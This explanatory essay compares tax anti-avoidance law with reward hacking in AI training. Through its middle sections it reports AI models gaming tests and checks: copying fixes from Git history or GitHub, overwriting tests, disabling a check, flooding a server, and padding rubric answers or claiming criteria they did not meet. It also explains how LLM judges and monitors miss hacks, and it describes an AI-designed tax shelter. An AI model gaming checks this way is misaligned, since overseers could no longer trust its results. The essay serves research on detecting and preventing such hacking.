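The code usually comes with its history, which a program called Git records. If the developer leaves in the later part of the history, the model can copy the original fix from it. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training AI agents, describes a model that did this with a bug in Django, a tool for building websites. On other tasks, models copied the missing code from a folder of build files or from a second copy of the project. The developers removed the history and these copies.

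Deleting every local copy is not enough if the model can use the internet. *Avalon-M1* (2026), another training report, describes an audit of 66 sessions in which one such patch had removed the history. In 24 of them, the model had downloaded the project or the fix from GitHub, a website that hosts code. The developers then restricted which sites, and which pages on them, each environment could reach.

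The sequence resembles the British one from gold to diamonds, but it may be easier to end. Almost anything can serve as a saleable asset, whereas a model can copy the fix only if it can find it. Cutting off the internet blocks GitHub and every other site, including those nobody had thought of. Like the British rule on readily convertible assets, this patch works because it covers what the exploits have in common.

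*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes an attempt to close every exploit. After cleaning the training environments, the developers used a "hack agent", a model tasked with finding the exploits that remained. They fixed what it found and ran it again, until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment. This is the best counterexample to the idea that patching must go on forever. But the result depends on how good the hack agent is, and the model in training may eventually become better than the hack agent at finding exploits. *Avalon-M1* reports that 519 of 2,698 "MiMo coding tasks" still had the finished code on the project's main branch, although these may not be the tasks that the hack agent had cleared.

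### Tests that accept the wrong answer

Removing leaks doesn't fix weak tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 attempts from a set that developers had used to train a coding model. In 19.4% of them, the model's code passed the tests but behaved differently from the real fix in a situation the bug report described. The model may not have been trying to cheat, but training on these attempts would still have rewarded wrong answers.

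The audit's remedy is an extra test for each exploit, which counts only if the correct solution passes it and the exploit fails it. For the earlier sorting program that stored the answers to five test lists, a sixth list would meet both conditions. A test that required a particular sorting method might also reject the exploit, but it could reject correct programs too. Legislatures have no equally quick way to check that a new tax rule spares honest taxpayers.

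Other patches can interfere with legitimate work. Some projects use labels in their Git history to determine their version number, so deleting the whole history stops them from building properly. The training method in *One to More, More to One* (2026) therefore keeps the older labels and removes only the later ones that could reveal the fix. It also scans the record of each attempt for signs that the model searched for the original project or downloaded the answer.

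### Rates before and after a fix

Developers rarely publish cheating rates from before and after a patch. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, comes closest to doing so. The team had already removed later history from its training tasks and disabled internet access where a task did not need it, but considered these steps insufficient on their own.

The team then recorded how often a model tried different shortcuts. The model searched the project's history in 21% of attempts and solved 57% of those tasks, slightly below its overall rate of 60%, which suggests that the cleaned history no longer helped. In 4% of attempts it retrieved a finished solution from elsewhere, and it solved 72% of those tasks. The comparison is imperfect because models may take shortcuts more often on hard tasks, but it suggests that the remaining reward from shortcuts came from routes the patches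 had missed.

The team added a judge that filtered out badly designed tasks and a monitor that examined how the model reached its answers. On three versions of SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding tasks, the share of tasks the model solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If the two shares add up to the model's total score, that total fell from about 69% to 61%, and a developer who looked only at the total would have thought the model had become worse.

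The judge and the monitor both do more than block known exploits, and the published totals don't separate their effects, so these figures don't show that patches alone can nearly eliminate reward hacking.

Evidence from evaluations is clearer about one simple fix, restoring the original test files before scoring. A model is no longer learning during an evaluation, but it can still exploit the scoring. In late 2025 Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the American standards agency NIST, described searching the agency's old evaluation records for cheating. Several models had edited the test files on coding tasks, for example to skip tests they would have failed. According to CAISI, this never worked, because the scoring system restored the original files first. Without this protection, the exploit is trivial. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, a post by the developers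 of another benchmark, describes coding tasks that an agent could pass simply by overwriting the tests.

Restoring the test files did not stop models from changing the program being tested. OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, but it disabled the check instead. CAISI found that models had passed at least 0.2% of their attempts on this benchmark in such ways, and another 0.1% by looking up newer versions of the code. The agency has since decided to run its coding evaluations entirely offline. It has not published rates from after the change, but it cites an earlier case in which models' performance fell by about 15% after the company Scale AI blocked access to a site that hosted many benchmark answers.

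The highest rate, at least 4.8%, came from a cybersecurity test in which models had to exploit a specific flaw in a server. Some of them crashed the server by flooding it with data instead. CAISI responded by telling models that they must use the described flaw and that an attempt would fail if they caused the same result in any other way. This rule is broader than a patch that blocks only the flood, because it also covers methods nobody has thought of, but someone still has to read the record and decide how the model got its result. The agency also relaxed an old rule against looking up further details of the flaw, because human researchers would reasonably download and study the program's source code.

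A patch that stops an exploit from working may not stop models from trying it. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models hard tasks in an environment with no internet access and no later project history. Nearly all of them still searched for the answer, mostly on the hardest tasks, and some moved on from the project's history to the rest of the computer. Gui thinks they learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but the experiment did not compare models trained with and without leaks. If Gui is right, a model may keep the habit after a developer patches its environment late in training, and the habit will succeed again wherever another leak appears.

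### Searching the tax code for loopholes

Governments could use the same kind of search to find loopholes in their own laws before taxpayers do. Tax law is much harder to search than the airline environment, because a scheme may combine provisions from different parts of a very large body of law.

One approach is to translate some of the law into computer code and search it systematically. *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) did this for a small set of rules on multinational companies. Its program could create subsidiaries in different countries, move the rights to a technology between them, and calculate the group's profit after tax. All the structures compared did the same business in the same countries, so under well-designed laws they should have made similar profits. But some made far more, and the most profitable group relied heavily on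 two Dutch provisions that formed part of the "Dutch sandwich", a well-known way of routing profits through the Netherlands to a tax haven. The program found the scheme without instructions, but the researchers had chosen the rules with that scheme in mind.

Writing the rules in code takes a lot of work, so other researchers have asked language models to read the law directly. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on a known inconsistency in the American tax code. The model found it with only one of three wordings of the request.

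*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) presents a larger test called Shelter Check, which contains 36 American tax schemes, 29 of them from the IRS's list. A tax expert spent at least nine hours on each scheme, working out its steps, the relevant law and the reasons it might succeed.

The models were poor at recognising schemes that could not work. The researchers changed one step in each scheme so that it would certainly fail, then asked the models whether the result was at least "viable", meaning roughly that a taxpayer could make a reasonable case for it. An expert would have rejected all 36. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Google's Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20. In another test, the models had to fill in a missing step from a known scheme, and the best model gave essentially the original step only slightly more than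 half the time.

The hardest task was to design a whole scheme. The researchers gave two models from 2024 the taxpayer's situation, the goal and the relevant law, but none of the steps. A tax expert graded the 72 answers from 0 to 3. An answer that looked nothing like the known scheme could still earn a 3 if it worked under the law and made commercial sense. OpenAI's o1-preview earned the top grade for 11 of its 36 answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 7. Many of o1-preview's other answers received a 0.

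One of the successful answers appeared to be new. It combined a bank-managed trust fund with a straddle, the pair of opposite bets that some American shelters relied on. Suppose, using invented figures, that one bet loses $1 million and the other gains $1 million. The taxpayer owns 90% of the fund when it closes the losing bet, so $900,000 of the loss goes to her. Other investors then put in enough money to reduce her share to 10%. When the fund closes the winning bet later that year, she reports only $100,000 of the gain. She has a net tax loss of $800,000, although the two bets cancelled out.

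The researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier description of this scheme. But the model had a good starting point, since its instructions contained the law behind a listed scheme that also used trust funds and straddles. The IRS might well argue that the new scheme was "substantially similar" to the listed one. A government searching for unknown loopholes would not know in advance which provisions to give the model.

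It would also need a way to pick out the good answers. When newer models graded a sample of the generated schemes, their grades agreed poorly with the expert's. Claude Sonnet 4 graded half of them too high and never gave a 0. At the success rates in this test, an official would need to check about four schemes to find one that worked, and each check requires legal research by an expensive specialist.

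Developers have released much stronger models since these results, but nobody appears to have published a rerun of Shelter Check with models from 2026. The nearest newer result comes from the study of the simulated regulator. In an environment based on international rules against profit shifting, the trained model recovered 80% of the historical amendments, but it worked from a short summary of the rules, not the law itself. Blair-Stanek and colleagues have published only five of their 36 schemes, partly to keep the others out of future models' training data, so the test should still be usable on newer models.

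## Judgment-based graders: language models as judges

Developers who replace fixed tests with a judgment-based grader usually use a language model, because a training run produces far more answers than people could read. These graders differ in how much they have to judge, and not all of them resemble a GAAR.

### What the grader has to decide

Some graders compare an answer with a reference answer. If the correct answer to a maths problem is 0.5, the grader should accept "1/2" and "one half" and reject "0.6". A language model handles these variations better than a simple text comparison does. But the developer decided in advance what counts as correct, so this grader applies something closer to a specific rule than to a GAAR.

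Others use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a particular question. The criteria for a medical question might be that the answer names the right drug, gives the dose and mentions side effects. The grader marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric works like a detailed statute. Each criterion may need some interpretation, but an answer that meets them all earns the full reward even if it is poor as a whole.

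The closest counterpart to a GAAR is a grader that decides whether the work serves the aim of the task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that developers used alongside fixed tests. If a model's code passed the tests, a judge examined the code and the tests for evidence of reward hacking, and anything it classified as a successful hack received no reward. A GAAR likewise matters only once the taxpayer has satisfied the ordinary provisions. The developers also kept their fixes for specific exploits, such as removing later project history that could reveal the answer.

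Such a grader can apply either kind of purpose test. It can check whether the program achieves the purpose of the task, which corresponds to the purpose of a statute, or whether the model made an honest attempt, which corresponds to the purpose of the taxpayer. A program with an innocent bug may fail the first test but passes the second.

### Predicting which flaw a model will exploit

Some graders accept a lone bracket as the solution to a maths problem, or a bare claim that the answer is correct, even when they have a reference answer to check against. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which of these flaws a model would exploit first.

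Training can reinforce a bad answer only if the policy produces it and the grader accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculate a pattern's exposure, the number of rewards it should receive per training step when training begins. They multiply the rate at which the policy produces the pattern by the grader's false-positive rate for it and by the number of answers in a step.

Suppose the policy writes 256 answers in each training step. Pattern A appears in 2% of them, or about five, and the grader accepts it 61% of the time, so A earns about 3.1 rewards a step. Pattern B appears in only 0.4%, or about one, and the grader accepts it 90% of the time, so B earns about 0.9. The grader is worse at spotting B, but training rewards A more than three times as often, so the policy is likely to exploit A first. Similarly, a tax scheme that usually works and has thousands of users can cost a treasury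 more than a flawless one that only a few advisers know about.

To test this, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems with whole-number answers. The grader's verdict was the only reward. A separate program checked whether the answers were correct, but its results did not affect training. To measure each grader's false-positive rates, the researchers submitted 14 known patterns of bad answer to 471 problems. They then used 4,000 sample answers from the small model to estimate how often it produced each pattern.

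The original model produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, too few for training to reinforce. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The researchers rotated these shares between runs, so that each pattern was common in some and rare in others while each grader's flaws stayed the same.

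They carried out 36 main runs with seven graders. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong answers that used it and got past the grader had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate was exploited first in six of these runs, and the pattern the policy produced most often in only two. Exposure also predicted the timing fairly well, since doubling it roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began.

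A grader's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. One grader, fine-tuned to check maths answers, scored 97.9% on a sample of the policy's answers, yet the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from scored only 93.3%, but the policy exploited it in only one of three. The fine-tuned grader was much more likely to accept some of the patterns. The most robust grader, xVerify, has only half a billion parameters. It accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of the problems, and the policy did not exploit it in any of its six runs.

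### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. None of the 12 runs on easier problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight, led to exploitation. The graders accepted the bad patterns about equally often in both groups.

The gap probably comes from how the training method uses rewards. It compares each answer with seven others to the same problem. If the grader accepts only one of the eight, that answer is far above the group's average and training reinforces it strongly. If the grader accepts six, each accepted answer is only slightly above average. An accepted exploit on a hard problem therefore had about 2.6 times as much influence on the model as one on an easy problem. The hard and easy problems came from partly different sources, though, so difficulty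 may not explain the whole gap.

### Blocking one pattern by rule

Lyu and colleagues also repeated four of the runs with the equivalent of a reward patch, a rule that rejected one pattern whatever the grader decided. The policy still exploited another pattern in all four.

In two of these runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate. The policy had first exploited a different pattern in the original run, and it exploited that one again. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first. The policy then exploited a different pattern, with a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, out of 300. Patching the flaw that looks worst in an audit may therefore have no effect, and even patching the flaw that a policy would exploit first may delay exploitation only briefly.

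The researchers recorded their predictions before training, and those based on exposure correctly identified the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the grader accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% for the model's answers in general, so training would reinforce it only weakly.

Exposure also predicts only which exploit appears first. In a later run with almost the same figures as patterns A and B above, the policy began exploiting the equivalents of A at step 50 and B at step 70, and by the end B had replaced A. Once most answers used A, its 61% chance of acceptance was no longer above average, while B's 90% still was. A developer who measures exposure only once, before training, would miss the switch to B.

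The study used one small policy, and the researchers planted the patterns themselves, so the results don't show how often such exploitation would arise on its own. They repeated the test with only two patterns making up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and exposure identified the first exploit in all six runs. The graders also judged only whether an answer matched the reference. Nobody has shown that exposure works as well for graders that judge the purpose of the work, although the same reasoning should apply to any grader that accepts some bad answers more readily than others.

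Newer graders may have fewer of these flaws, but the improvement is uneven. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, accepted a lone bracket on about 85% of the problems. Qwen3.8-27B, from the same year, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5% of the problems. The researchers decided not to train against Qwen3.8-27B because the exposure would have been too low.

### How often rubric graders are wrong

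Rubrics let developers train models on questions that have no single correct answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested five possible graders on medical and scientific questions. They compared each grader's decisions with the majority decision of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The table shows each grader's errors as a percentage of all the criteria it assessed.

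| Grader | Medicine: wrongly marked as met | Medicine: wrongly marked as unmet | Science: wrongly marked as met | Science: wrongly marked as unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

These percentages are shares of all criteria, including those the answers met, so each grader must have accepted a higher share of the unmet criteria. Every grader was too generous more often than too strict. Generosity is the more dangerous error in training because the policy learns to produce more of whatever earns an undeserved reward.

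This happened when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. At regular intervals, they measured what share of the criteria the grader had newly begun to mark as met were rejected by all three stronger models. In medicine, the share rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end, and in science from 63% to 75%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards.

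An independent medical test, HealthBench, showed a similar difference. The model trained with the weaker grader reached its best score at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the one trained with the stronger grader kept improving. The stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, costs much more to run, which gives developers a reason to use the weaker one.

The stronger grader made about a seventh as many errors of this kind, but of much the same types. In about a third of all the cases, for example, a criterion required two things and the grader accepted an answer containing only one.

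Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give rubric graders known biases to see when a model starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a second, stronger grader to look for the same problem in a training run. Every 20 steps, both graders assess the model's answers to a separate set of questions, and the researchers count the criteria that the training grader accepts but the stronger one rejects. These disagreements are a useful warning sign, though the stronger grader can also be wrong.

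### Satisfying the rubric with a worse answer

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a poor answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the term "rubric exploitation" for answers that score well on the criteria while violating their spirit. Tax avoidance is usually described in very similar terms.

The way a rubric adds up its criteria can cause this. Suppose a medical rubric gives 4 points for the correct dose and 1 point each for six less important details. An answer that gives only the correct dose scores 4 out of 10, while one that gets the dose wrong but includes all six details scores 6, although it could harm the patient. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that standard rubrics let easy criteria make up for a critical one. A developer can instead group criteria so that an answer earns a group's points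 only if it meets every criterion in the group.

Many rubrics also leave out what an answer should avoid. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, about 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding faults or checking that claims were true. A rubric's author can list the facts a good answer needs much more easily than all the ways an answer could mislead.

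The researchers asked the three stronger models to compare medical answers from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. They preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about 1 point for completeness but lost nearly 3 for conciseness and almost 1 for factual correctness. They had become longer and contained more false claims.

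This is the best evidence in the rubric studies for a more general test of quality, because the same models reached opposite conclusions when they judged without the rubric. But nobody had trained a policy to score well on those judgments. Such training might have revealed flaws in the models' general judgment too, and they may favor short answers more strongly than human readers would.

Graders can also give too much weight to a model's description of its own work. In an experiment from *OPD Before RL* (2026), answers increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric even when they lacked the explanation it asked for. By step 600, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of the questions, so the rubric could no longer separate good answers from bad ones there. The researchers regraded 3,082 suspicious answers with instructions to ignore such claims, and their stricter grading method requires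 the grader to point to supporting text. Australian courts are similarly wary of taxpayers' accounts of their own motives.

### Graders that look for cheating

A grader that judges work by the aim of the task can miss a hack or penalise honest work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) measured both kinds of mistake on 154 difficult programming problems. The coding agents could read and edit most of the tests, so they had many chances to cheat. A judge then read the problem and the final program, and classified the program as a legitimate attempt, a reward hack or a heuristic, which is a partial method that may pass the tests without solving the problem, such as always returning zero for large inputs.

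The main comparison covered 308 programs written by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. On the 145 problems with clear instructions and fair tests, GPT-5 missed no known hacks and wrongly flagged one legitimate program, apparently because the program contained an adjustable setting. GPT-4.1 made no errors. The much older GPT-3.5 missed four hacks and wrongly flagged one program.

The other nine problems were ambiguous. Some, for example, had several correct answers but tests that accepted only one, so copying the expected output might be an agent's only realistic way to pass. GPT-5 made four errors on the 18 programs for these problems, two false positives and two false negatives. Gabor and colleagues thought nearly all of these errors were borderline cases in which GPT-5's view was defensible. A judge applying a GAAR has the same difficulty when the purpose of a tax provision is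 unclear.

The judges also did better than extra hidden tests, which a few honest programs failed and some heuristics passed. But the comparison included only 12 confirmed hacks, and human reviewers focused on programs that an automated method had flagged, so they could have missed other hacks. The agents were also not learning from the judges' decisions.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested what happens when a model does learn from them. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could cheat on by replacing the tests. The judge, a much larger Qwen model, received a general description of reward hacking but no mention of this loophole, much as a GAAR describes abuse without naming the scheme. The researchers set the judge's threshold to wrongly flag about 5% of honest answers, and penalized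 each flagged answer.

Most of the training runs still ended in reward hacking. The resulting models solved slightly more problems than before training, but far fewer than a model trained without the loophole.

The researchers then simulated less accurate judges by randomly reversing some of the correct verdicts. Simulated judges that were right only 70% or 90% of the time prevented hacking as well as the real judge or better, even though the real judge had been at least as accurate before training. Unlike a real judge's mistakes, which follow patterns, random mistakes give a model nothing to learn, because no type of hack is more likely than another to escape detection.

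The rewards show why a judge with random errors can work. In this experiment, a program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 for passing the tests. A hack therefore earned 3.5 points, but the judge correctly caught it 90% of the time and took away 3 points, leaving an average of 0.8. An honest attempt earned about 1.25 on average, even though it often failed the tests and the judge sometimes penalised it by mistake. Honest work earned a higher reward as long as the model could not find a hack that the judge usually missed.

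Using a second judge may help less than developers hope. Wong and colleagues tried four judges that had performed similarly before training. In three of the runs with the original judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. The other three judges were not used in those runs, but their accuracy on the same answers still fell by 30% to 34%, so the judges shared many weaknesses. However, stronger judges held up better when the researchers used them in training.

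Easier problems also helped, which fits the results of Lyu and colleagues. Without a judge, the model learned to hack in every run on hard problems but in only 60% of runs on an easier set. When the researchers combined easier problems with a stronger judge and a lower threshold for flagging answers, hacking in a medical chat task fell to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with no loss of performance. The same changes stopped a model from inventing facts in short biographies, where the original judge had made no difference. These results depended on accepting more penalties for honest answers in order to miss fewer hacks, because a lower threshold flags more of both.

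Penalties also had to be large and frequent, because light or rare ones did not reduce hacking at all. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also found that larger penalties for detected hacks worked better. On two sets of programming problems outside the training data, they reduced the hacking rate from 38% to 15% and from 14% to 3%. These penalties were subtracted directly from the reward, unlike those in the simulated-regulator study.

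### A model judging its own loopholes

Loopholes in regulations are harder to recognise than programs that cheat on tests, which are fairly easy to spot because the task has a clear aim and the trick is visible in the code. When Liu and colleagues asked the model they had trained in the simulated-regulator study to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative.

The result varied greatly between areas of regulation. The model reliably recognised exploits whose descriptions raised explicit legal or ethical issues, but often missed those that relied on unclear procedures or on how several institutions' rules interacted. Tax schemes such as Liberty Global's often depend on interactions between rules.

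Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on a model's self-assessment as their main defence. The 37% figure is weaker evidence about graders in general, because the model was reviewing its own plans after training had rewarded it for producing them. A separate or stronger model might have flagged more. The figure also covers only missed loopholes, so it doesn't show how often the model would have flagged an honest plan. That rate matters because a grader that flagged every plan would catch all the loopholes but be useless for training.

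## When a rule costs less than a standard

A judge who decides whether a transaction defeats the purpose of a law needs more time and evidence than an official who checks it against a list, but somebody has to write the list first. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) turned this trade-off into an economic theory. Kaplow defines a rule as setting out what the law requires before people act, and a standard as leaving part of that to whoever judges the case afterwards. A specific anti-avoidance rule is close to a pure rule, while a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) is close to a pure standard.

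### How often the question comes up

A rule usually costs more to create, because the legislature has to study the conduct and settle the details in advance. A standard costs more each time someone uses it, because taxpayers pay advisers to predict how it will apply and courts have to work out answers that a rule would have supplied. The better choice therefore depends on how many cases there will be.

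Suppose a rule costs 100 more to draft than a standard, and the standard costs 2 more per case. The two cost the same at 50 cases. With 10 cases the standard is cheaper by 80, and with 1,000 cases the rule is cheaper by 1,900. (These figures, like those in the other calculations below, are illustrations and not estimates.)

This is a good reason for tax law to consist mostly of rules. Millions of people receive wages every month, and they shouldn't need a lawyer to find out whether wages are taxable. Drafting a rule about bonuses paid in platinum sponge would have been a waste of time before anyone thought of paying bonuses that way.

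Kaplow's second point is that people are more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. Suppose the owner of a small firm would gain 4 by knowing how a planned deal will be taxed. If the law is a rule, looking it up costs her 1, so she does. If it is a standard, advice on how a court would apply it costs 6, so she guesses. She may guess wrong even if the court would apply the standard perfectly.

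*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is. A rule can be very simple, and a judge applying a standard may have to weigh many facts, such as the eight matters in Australia's Part IVA. This distinction matters for the complaint that rules catch the wrong people. The invented rule against the German flat swap would also have caught two nurses who exchanged jobs and flats, because it was crude. The legislature could have exempted them in advance by writing a longer rule.

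### Rare transactions that don't stay rare

Kaplow's basic calculation assumes a fixed number of cases, but in tax the number depends on the law. David Weisbach, a law professor at the University of Chicago, made this point central to his argument for anti-abuse standards in his 1999 article *Formalism in the Tax Law*.

Tax drafters, unlike lawmakers in most other fields, can't safely ignore rare situations, because an odd transaction that is taxed too lightly will attract users until it is common. Few British employers would have had reason to pay staff in gold before avoiding National Insurance made it worthwhile. Without a general anti-avoidance rule, the drafter has to deal with every odd transaction that planners might use, which makes the statute longer. A general rule allows the statute to stay simple and cover the ordinary transactions, even though its provisions alone would give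 silly results if people exploited them.

Suppose there are five common ways of paying a bonus and 40 strange ones, and a specific rule for each costs 100 to draft. Covering all 45 costs 4,500. Covering only the five common ones costs 500, and a general rule can cover the rest. If each dispute under the general rule costs 20, this combination is cheaper as long as there are fewer than 200 disputes. The number should be well below that if the general rule discourages people from trying the strange methods.

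This works only if legislatures take the chance to simplify, and they often don't. The Tax Law Review Committee, quoted by Seely, objected to the British plan of 1998 partly because it offered no satisfactory opportunities for simpler legislation. Canada repealed some specific rules when it adopted its GAAR, but Australia has added two special rules for multinationals since 2015. A government that doubts whether judges will apply the general rule has a good reason to keep its specific ones, which leaves taxpayers with both a long statute and an uncertain standard.

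### The cost of a series of patches

The next calculation adds the avoiders' reactions. Suppose a scheme costs the treasury £100 million a year, the government takes two years to close it, and 80% of the users then move to a new scheme that works equally well. The first scheme costs £200 million before the patch arrives. The second has 80% as many users and costs £160 million, the third costs £128 million, and so on. The total is

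100 × 2 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = £1,000 million, or £1 billion.

After ten years and five patches, about a third of the original users would still be avoiding tax.

The government can cut the total to £500 million by halving the delay to one year, for example through a disclosure regime like DOTAS. If the delay stays at two years but only 40% of users move on after each patch, the total falls to about £333 million. With both changes, it falls to about £167 million.

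Reducing movement helps most when nearly everyone moves. Cutting it from 80% to 70% saves £333 million, while cutting it from 40% to 30% saves about £48 million. That favours a patch like the one Britain eventually wrote for bonuses, which covered any asset the employee could easily turn into money. A general rule can reduce movement further because it already covers the next scheme. It can also recover tax from the first scheme's users, which the formula doesn't count.

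The formula assumes that planners never run out of schemes and that each new scheme is as profitable as the last. Either assumption may be too pessimistic. If each new scheme costs more to design or saves less tax, the losses will shrink faster. But the scale of the illustration is plausible. According to Seely, the British customs department estimated in 1999 that marketed VAT schemes had cost about £1 billion a year since the late 1980s. VAT was then raising about £50 billion a year.

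The department also explained that it is hard to decide how broad a patch should be, because a narrow one can open up new avoidance and a wide one can hurt businesses that aren't avoiding anything. It proposed "mini-GAARs", each a general rule for one area of VAT, such as construction. The Inland Revenue doubted that this would work for companies' direct taxes, because schemes to avoid those taxes often exploit how different parts of the law interact. A planner could presumably escape a general rule for one area by moving part of the scheme into another.

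### How likely defeat has to be

The number of users who move on depends partly on whether the next scheme is a good bet. If a scheme saves *s*, costs a fee *f* and carries a penalty *p* when it fails, a buyer who cares only about the average result should refuse it when the chance of defeat is above

(*s* − *f*) ÷ (*s* + *p*).

In the earlier British example, the saving is 40 and the fee is 5, so this gives 87.5% without a penalty and about 55% with the penalty of 24.

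The chance that a scheme is defeated is the chance that the authority finds it multiplied by the chance that the authority then wins. Suppose the authority finds 60% of schemes and can defeat a quarter of those under ordinary law. The buyer then faces a 15% chance of defeat, and a later patch that applies only to the future doesn't change this. A general rule that lets the authority win 80% of the time raises the chance to 48%, but even with the penalty, the scheme is still worth buying. Better disclosure alone, so that the authority finds 75% of schemes, would raise the chance only from 15% to 19%. With both, it reaches 60%, and the scheme is no longer worth buying.

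The government could rely on a larger penalty instead. If the chance of defeat were only 30%, the penalty would have to be about 77 to deter her, nearly twice the tax at stake. But a court may also impose the penalty by mistake. A company with an honest but unusual transaction that saves 40 in tax might face a 5% risk of a wrong decision. Its expected loss from the penalty would be 1.2 if the penalty were 24 and about 3.9 if it were 77, on top of the tax saving it may lose.

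### Can a principle be more certain than a rule?

Kaplow's model assumes that rules are easier to predict than standards. John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, thinks this is true only in simple and stable fields. In *Making tax law more certain*, he proposes a structure for complex fields that keep changing. The legislature would first enact broad principles, including one against avoidance, and then write rules for the most common transactions. If a rule and a principle conflicted, the principle would take precedence.

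Suppose the principle said that reward for work is taxable in any form, and the rules listed cash, gold and diamonds. NMB, which paid its directors in platinum sponge, argued that the government had permitted any asset it left off the list. Under Braithwaite's structure that argument would fail, because the list would only help people apply the principle. Everyone involved could have predicted that result, whereas under the real regulations the High Court had to decide the question.

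*The coherent principles approach to tax law design*, by Pinder, makes a related case for the Australian Treasury's attempt to draft new tax provisions this way. Pinder argues that the resulting law can be more certain as well as simpler and more flexible. Unlike a vague rule, a principle on this account states the essence of what the law is meant to achieve in a whole field, in terms that connect with what readers know about the real world.

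A principle works if readers agree about what it means for the transaction in front of them. They probably would agree about platinum sponge. But in *PepsiCo*, the judges disagreed about whether a bottler had paid for a brand or only for concentrate, and a principle that "payments for brands are royalties" would not have helped. Principles are also little help with provisions that are compromises, such as a tax cut for firms with fewer than ten employees, because no principle explains why the limit is ten.

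Existing GAARs are not a fair test of Braithwaite's proposal, because legislatures have mostly added them to detailed statutes whose rules still apply in the ordinary way. *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance* describes anti-abuse rules as notoriously hard to apply in common-law countries with such statutes. It still calls them arguably essential, because people who think the tax system is unfair may become less willing to pay voluntarily.

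Judith Freedman reaches a similar position on more constitutional grounds. In a 2004 article in the *British Tax Review* she supported a statutory general anti-avoidance principle. If Parliament enacts one, judges no longer have to choose between allowing a contrived scheme and inventing a doctrine that Parliament never authorised, the choice that troubled Lord Hoffmann. She later insisted on safeguards and a focus on egregious cases, which fits this view because a principle gives judges authority without defining its limits.

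Freedman's *Responsive Regulation, Risk and Rules* also describes how Braithwaite's work on "responsive regulation" has influenced tax authorities, which rate taxpayers by risk and concentrate enforcement on the riskier ones. In Kaplow's terms, this cuts the cost of a standard because fewer cases need expensive judgment. But it is hard to decide who is low-risk when the concern is avoidance. A company that files every form correctly and conceals nothing may look trustworthy and still have the most elaborate schemes.

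### The case for reading the statute literally

Joseph Isenbergh, another Chicago law professor, attacked judge-made anti-avoidance doctrines in a 1982 article, *Musings on Form and Substance in Taxation*. Judges who use these doctrines say they are looking past a transaction's form to its substance. Isenbergh objected that many tax concepts exist only because a statute defines them, so there is often no deeper substance to find. A "reorganisation" is whatever Congress defined it to be, and a court that refuses to apply the definition is replacing the law with its own idea of a sensible tax.

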